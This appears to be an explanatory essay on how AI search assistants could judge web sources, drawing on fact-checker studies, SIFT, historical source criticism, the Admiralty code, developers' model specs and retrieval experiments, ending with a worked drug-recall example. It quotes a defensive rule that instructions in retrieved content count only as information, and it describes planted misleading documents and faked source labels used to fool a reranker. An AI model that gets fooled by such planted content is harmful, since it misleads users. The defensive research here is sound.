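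In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates, and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites. The participants thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens, and could leave a page at any time to search elsewhere.

In one task, participants compared articles on school bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article had an abstract, ten references and a doctor's name. In another task, participants judged an article on minimumwage.com warning that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site is presented as a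 project of a non-profit research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Score for judging minimumwage.com (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
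| Traced minimumwage.com to the lobbying firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |

The times exclude two historians and nine students who never left the page. The last row includes people who succeeded only after the researchers told them to find out who was behind the site.

The fact-checkers did well because they used what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading, which means judging a page by leaving it to find out what others say about its source. One checker spent eight seconds on the College's article before searching for the organisation's name and reading about the split on Wikipedia. On returning to the article, the checker recognised its advice that schools should single out no group for protection as an argument against programmes for gay pupils. Someone who had read only the article would probably have missed this.

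Another checker took a little over two minutes to check minimumwage.com. The self-description of the institute behind the site didn't help, so the checker searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and opened a watchdog's entry. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had gone to the institute's address and seen no sign of an institute. The checker then traced the quotation to a radio report to confirm it was real, so the conclusion rested on the reporter's firsthand observation.

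Seven of the ten historians mentioned the College's references, mostly as a reason to trust the article, although one reference was to an online dictionary and two were to Yahoo News blogs. A book review, MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, suggests that historians trust references because they are used to relying on several safeguards that guard against dishonest citation in scholarly publishing, none of which applies to an unfamiliar website.

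Leaving a page to check it doesn't help if the search leads back to the same party. One historian used a badly worded query to look up minimumwage.com and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site's research. A search agent that meets a synthetic consensus has the same problem.

The groups were small, and the scoring favoured the fact-checkers' method because it mostly rewarded finding out who ran a site. The study didn't test whether participants could tell if the article's claims about wages were true. Journalists and watchdogs had also looked into both organisations, so there was information to find. A fact-checker who looked up the anonymous author of the lead-paint article would find nothing. The study is good evidence that lateral reading exposes organisations that aren't what they seem, but much weaker evidence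 about how to judge an unknown individual.

### SIFT

Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, turned this kind of checking into a routine for students. Readers first *stop* and ask whether they know the site and its reputation. If they don't, they *investigate the source*, which may take only a minute. They can also *find better coverage* by ignoring the page they started with and looking for the best account of its claim. Finally, they *trace* claims, quotations and pictures to their original context to see whether the page represented them fairly.

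According to *SIFT*, a page about the method's history, Caulfield meant the method to replace checklists such as the CRAAP test, which asks about a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. He argued that these checklists came from the criteria librarians use to choose books and are poorly suited to the open web. A reader can also complete most of a checklist like this without leaving the page, and a fabricator can supply every answer.

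Finding better coverage is particularly useful to an assistant because it often makes the original page irrelevant. Caulfield's example is a report from a koala charity that koalas have just become extinct. The reader doesn't need to decide how honest the charity is, since other organisations would certainly have covered the extinction. An assistant that finds a health agency's advice on lead paint can drop the anonymous article's general advice without judging the article. This doesn't work for the lead readings from the author's own windows, because nobody else will have covered them.

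### Historical source criticism

Historians have long had to judge documents whose authors are dead. Their classic handbook, Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), divides this work into external and internal criticism. In external criticism, the historian works out who produced a document, when, and from what earlier material. Internal criticism covers what the writer meant, whether they were in a position to know it, and whether they had a reason to lie.

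External criticism treats shared errors as evidence of copying. If two manuscripts contain the same unusual mistake, one scribe probably copied the other or both copied a third, because people working separately seldom make the same one. This method still works on the web, because a language model can reword a page completely and still keep its wrong date or misspelt name. Shared errors can therefore reveal a common origin even when the wording no longer matches.

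Internal criticism applies to individual statements rather than whole documents. A general's memoir may be reliable about where the army camped but not about who lost the battle. Historians also give extra weight to statements that damage the person making them, since people seldom invent those. The hot-dog ranking is the opposite case, since it put its own author first.

These questions suit web pages well, yet most of the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study did badly. They asked who had written the article but relied on the article itself for the answer. Archivists have usually recorded where a document came from before a historian opens it, whereas web readers have to establish that themselves.

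### The Admiralty code

Around the time of the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed a grading system that NATO countries still use in various forms. It gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the claim.

| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
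| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability can't be judged | 6: truth can't be judged |

Grading the source and the report separately lets an officer record that a good source has sent an unlikely report (B5), or that a known liar has said something that others confirm (E1). The code also separates a source with a bad record (E) from one with no record (F). An assistant with a single credibility score would tend to lose these distinctions and treat a first-time author like a known fraud.

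In practice, people find it hard to grade the source and the claim separately. When American researchers examined graded reports from an army exercise in the 1960s, they found mostly matching pairs such as B2 and C3, as if officers had judged the claim by its source. The labels are also vague, so one officer may call a claim "probably true" when another would call it "possibly true". A model could give percentages instead, but it might confuse source and claim just as readily.

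### The verifiability approach

Researchers who study lying once hoped to catch liars by counting details, because people who remember an event tend to describe it more fully. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) improved on this in *Exploiting liars' verbal strategies by examining the verifiability of details*, reasoning that liars want to sound detailed but fear giving investigators anything to check.

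In one study, 38 people wrote true or false accounts of what they had just been doing, and coders counted the details that someone could check separately from those that nobody could. Buying a coffee by card at a named shop is checkable because the shop and the bank have records, whereas walking alone and feeling cold leaves nothing to check. Liars gave fewer checkable details than truthful people but about as many uncheckable ones. In a follow-up, the researchers told some participants that checkable details would count in their favour. Truthful people then supplied more of them, but liars on the whole couldn't. Later reviews of many such experiments confirm the difference, but it is moderate, and anyone using it to judge a single statement would often be wrong.

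The method won't work unchanged on the web. The liars in these experiments held back checkable details because they expected somebody to check them. An anonymous site owner has little to fear from a check, and the invented evidence in *The Facade of Truth* became more persuasive as it gained dates and named broadcasters, all of which a reader could have checked. An assistant that only counted checkable details would therefore trust such evidence more. It has to check at least some of the details and treat a false one as strong evidence against the page.

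### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish general rules on how their models should treat retrieved text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) classes search results, documents and the output of other software as "conversational inputs", which don't come from anyone whose instructions Claude should follow. Claude should treat instructions in them as information. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites".

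On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition of the Model Spec, the corresponding document for OpenAI's own models. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes a new section on using context from memory, files and tools. Under this section, the model shouldn't use information just because it is there, and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is outdated or that the model has misread it. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask when a supplier's bank details have changed. This is close to what a fact-checker would do, because the agent checks with a person instead of judging how genuine the invoice looks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds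 that OpenAI's idea of honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty.

Both companies' rules are firmest about who may give a model instructions, which does little against a page that presents false evidence. Anthropic's rule covers such pages but leaves Claude the difficult part, working out which websites are unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. A convincing page from an unknown source is one of those hard cases.

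Written rules also describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. KIberblick notes that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Ranking pages by their source

The simplest way to build source checking into a system is to change the order of search results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a fixed number for its kind of source:

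score = similarity × source weight

The researchers weighted documents by origin: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for documents of unknown origin and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose these weights by judgement and tried them on 120 health documents and ten queries.

The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. "Relevant" here means on the right topic, so this doesn't show that the results became more accurate. The researchers had also planted ten documents with false or misleading medical claims, which are a better guide to accuracy. The share of these planted documents in the top five fell only from 32% to 28%. It halved for four queries, stayed the same for four and doubled for two.

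This result is weak given how easy the test made the task. Every planted document carried a label saying that AI or an ordinary user had written it, and the system accepted the label without checking it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that a deceiver could attach a more respectable label. When they did this to the planted documents, the system was worse at keeping them out. With so few queries, even the improvements may be due to chance.

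The weights also put documents from unknown sources at a disadvantage. An unknown document with a similarity of 0.80 to the query scores 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28, while a government page with a similarity of only 0.35 scores 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315. A page that answers the question exactly can therefore rank below one that barely touches on it. The system treats a source whose reliability cannot be judged, an F in the Admiralty code, almost as if it were an E, a source judged unreliable.

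### Pointing out conflicts to a model

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks a model's answer into separate claims and, for each claim, labels every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. It can then identify the claims that some documents support and others contradict, and prompt the model to answer again with that information.

Liu and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, with ten Google results for each question. Accuracy rose for all four models, including from 84.85% to 88.96% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 82.60% to 85.03% for gpt-oss-20b. On questions where the system found a conflict, Gemini corrected 74% of its 50 wrong answers and changed only about 3% of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

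The researchers then added a step in which a model first rated how trustworthy each document was. For gpt-oss-20b, the only model they tried it on, accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or roughly one more correct answer in nearly 800. Liu and colleagues call this a preliminary experiment, and a better version might help more. But they asked the model for a rating, while a fact-checker would have looked up the publisher.

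In one of the system's failures, a model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal. The system then drew attention to several authoritative-looking documents that said chewing it is illegal too, and the model switched to the wrong answer. More documents of the same kind would only have reinforced the error. The missing step was tracing the claim to the text of the law, which would have settled the question regardless of how many websites repeated the myth.

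Telling models to be careful achieved little. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-Mini write reports from conflicting documents, and found that some documents supported and others contradicted 51.3% of its claims. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and mention disagreements reduced that share only to 50.2%. The measure may be unfair to reports that attribute each view to its source, because it counts "A says this" and "B says that" as two disputed claims.

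Neither the ranking system nor ConflictScore used lateral reading, the fact-checkers' method of looking up what others say about a source. Their small gains from judging sources therefore don't show that lateral reading can't help models.

### A worked example: a drug recall

Suppose someone who takes Lorvastel, an invented blood-pressure tablet, asks an assistant whether the drug has been recalled. The assistant finds an 1,800-word article on an unfamiliar site called Medication Safety Bulletin. According to the article, the manufacturer has recalled batches LV2207, LV2208 and LV2211 because of a contaminant. It gives the contaminant level to two decimal places and an expiry date for each batch, and urges patients to stop taking the tablets at once.

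The article's length, decimals and confident tone provide almost no evidence, so the assistant can disregard them without counting them against the article. Internal criticism is more useful. Only the manufacturer, the regulator and people they have informed could know which batches are affected, so an anonymous site must have got its list from somewhere. The site also sells a herbal alternative to blood-pressure tablets, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger but doesn't make the recall false.

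Next, the assistant separates the article's claims and picks out what it can check. The claims are that there was a recall, that it covers three particular batches, and that patients should stop taking the tablets. The batch numbers are the best place to start, because a recall notice would list them and few unrelated pages would.

The assistant should check the drug regulator's public register of recalls, opening it at an address it already knows because a link in the article could lead to a copy. It finds a notice from ten days ago that recalls LV2207 and LV2208 because of the same contaminant. LV2211 isn't there. The notice tells patients not to stop the medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor, because untreated high blood pressure is the greater danger.

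Two of the three batch numbers are now confirmed, and the article's medical advice contradicts the regulator's. In the Admiralty code, the site is still rated F, but its claim about the first two batches is now rated 1. The third batch, LV2211, is still unconfirmed. Suppose the assistant gives even odds that it was recalled, since the article was right about the other two, and that a regulator adds a late batch to its register within ten days nine times out of ten. If LV2211 has been recalled, it has a 10% chance of still being missing from the register. If it hasn't, it is certain to be missing. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so the odds of a recall fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

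A search for "LV2211" brings up four more pages that list the batch as recalled. Three are on health sites and are worded quite differently, but all three give LV2207 the same expiry date as the article, which doesn't match the register. Because they make the same mistake, they almost certainly have the same origin as the article and add no evidence. The fourth is a pharmacy's notice to its customers. It has the right expiry date, appeared a day before the article, and refers to a letter from the manufacturer. The assistant can't find the letter on the manufacturer's site.

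If a pharmacy would be four times as likely to publish such a notice about a real recall as about a mistaken one, the odds rise to 4 to 10, a 29% chance. An assistant that read the same four pages without noticing where they came from, and so treated them as independent with a ratio of 4 each, would multiply the odds by 256 and put the chance at 96%.

The assistant can now say that the regulator has recalled LV2207 and LV2208. It can add that one pharmacy also lists LV2211, but the register doesn't, so this third recall is unconfirmed and probably wrong. A 29% chance that it is real still justifies calling a pharmacist, because the call takes a few minutes and a contaminated medicine could do lasting harm. The assistant should also pass on the regulator's advice not to stop the tablets without asking first.

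The model should also ask the user for the batch number on the box, since no search can find it. If the number is LV2105, the uncertainty about LV2211 doesn't matter to this user.

### Does relying on reputation shut out honest strangers?

In that example the assistant believed the regulator over the stranger. People could fairly object to making this a general rule, because honest people without a reputation would never be heard. A mild form of this happened on Freelancer.com when employers turned from proposals to work histories. Regulators and newspapers also make mistakes, and sometimes a patient or a nurse with a new blog is the first to notice.

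Reputation can also be faked, as the lobbying firm's institute shows. A system that trusts respectable sources gives deceivers a reason to appear respectable, which language models have also made easier.

Unknown writers can also earn trust by making claims that readers can check. Two of the batch numbers in the example matched the regulator's register, and they would have matched whoever had published them. The lead-paint writer can name the laboratory that tested the samples. In both cases the reader relies on the reputation of a third party rather than the writer's.

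An unfamiliar source can build a track record in this way over time, but not every confirmed claim should count. A fabricator could copy twenty genuine recalls from the register and add a false one, so matching the register doesn't show that a site has reliable information of its own. If a site reported twenty recalls before the regulator did, and the regulator later confirmed nineteen, that would be good evidence that the site had early information about recalls. It would still be little reason to trust the site's opinions on herbal medicine.

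This answers the objection for claims that somebody can check, but many honest people have no such claims to offer. A patient who reports an unusual side effect may be the only witness. An employee who exposes a company may have to leave out every identifying detail, and so would do badly on a verifiability test. An assistant can't establish that such people are telling the truth, but it can report what they say as one person's unconfirmed account, which is fairer than leaving it out and safer than repeating it as fact. Several such accounts from unconnected people begin to support one another, even though nobody can check any of them alone.

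So reputation works best as a starting point that checks can quickly override. The objection applies to systems that rely on reputation alone, such as a fixed list of source weights, but it is much weaker against an assistant that grades the claim separately and looks for someone who could confirm it.

### The cost of extra searching

Source checking can take a few minutes. Fact-checkers visited an average of six sites and took about three and a half minutes to trace minimumwage.com to the lobbying firm behind it. The historians who succeeded took six minutes. The checkers saved time by barely reading the original article. But according to Digital Promise, they spent longer than the others sorting through search results before choosing one, and chose more accurately.

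Checking everything would be wasteful. ConflictScore compares every claim with every document, so an answer with 20 claims and ten documents needs 200 comparisons. Even on a simpler task with a small, fast model, Liu and colleagues' system took almost ten seconds per item. Caulfield advises students to fit the check to their purpose. Someone who only wants to read or share an interesting story can stop once they know the publication is reputable, but someone doing serious research may have to verify individual claims.

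An assistant could apply the same rule with rough numbers. Suppose a check costs 2 cents in computing and waiting time, and lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 4%. The check is worth doing if a wrong answer would cost the user more than about 33 cents ($0.02 / 0.06). Almost any question about medicine or money meets that threshold, but most questions about films do not. The calculation should also account for true claims that a suspicious assistant would reject, since Chen and colleagues found that caution can make an assistant useless for legitimate requests.

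More searching doesn't always make a check more reliable. In the recall example, a fifth health site repeating "LV2211" would have added nothing, and most of the useful evidence came from the register. An assistant can stop searching when nothing it is likely to find would change its answer. For the first two batches, it reached that point as soon as it had read the regulator's notice.

A company that runs an assistant also has an advantage over a human fact-checker, because it can save what it finds about who is behind a website and reuse it for every user whose question leads there. This makes the cost per user very small. The company would have to repeat the check from time to time, because the site may have been sold.
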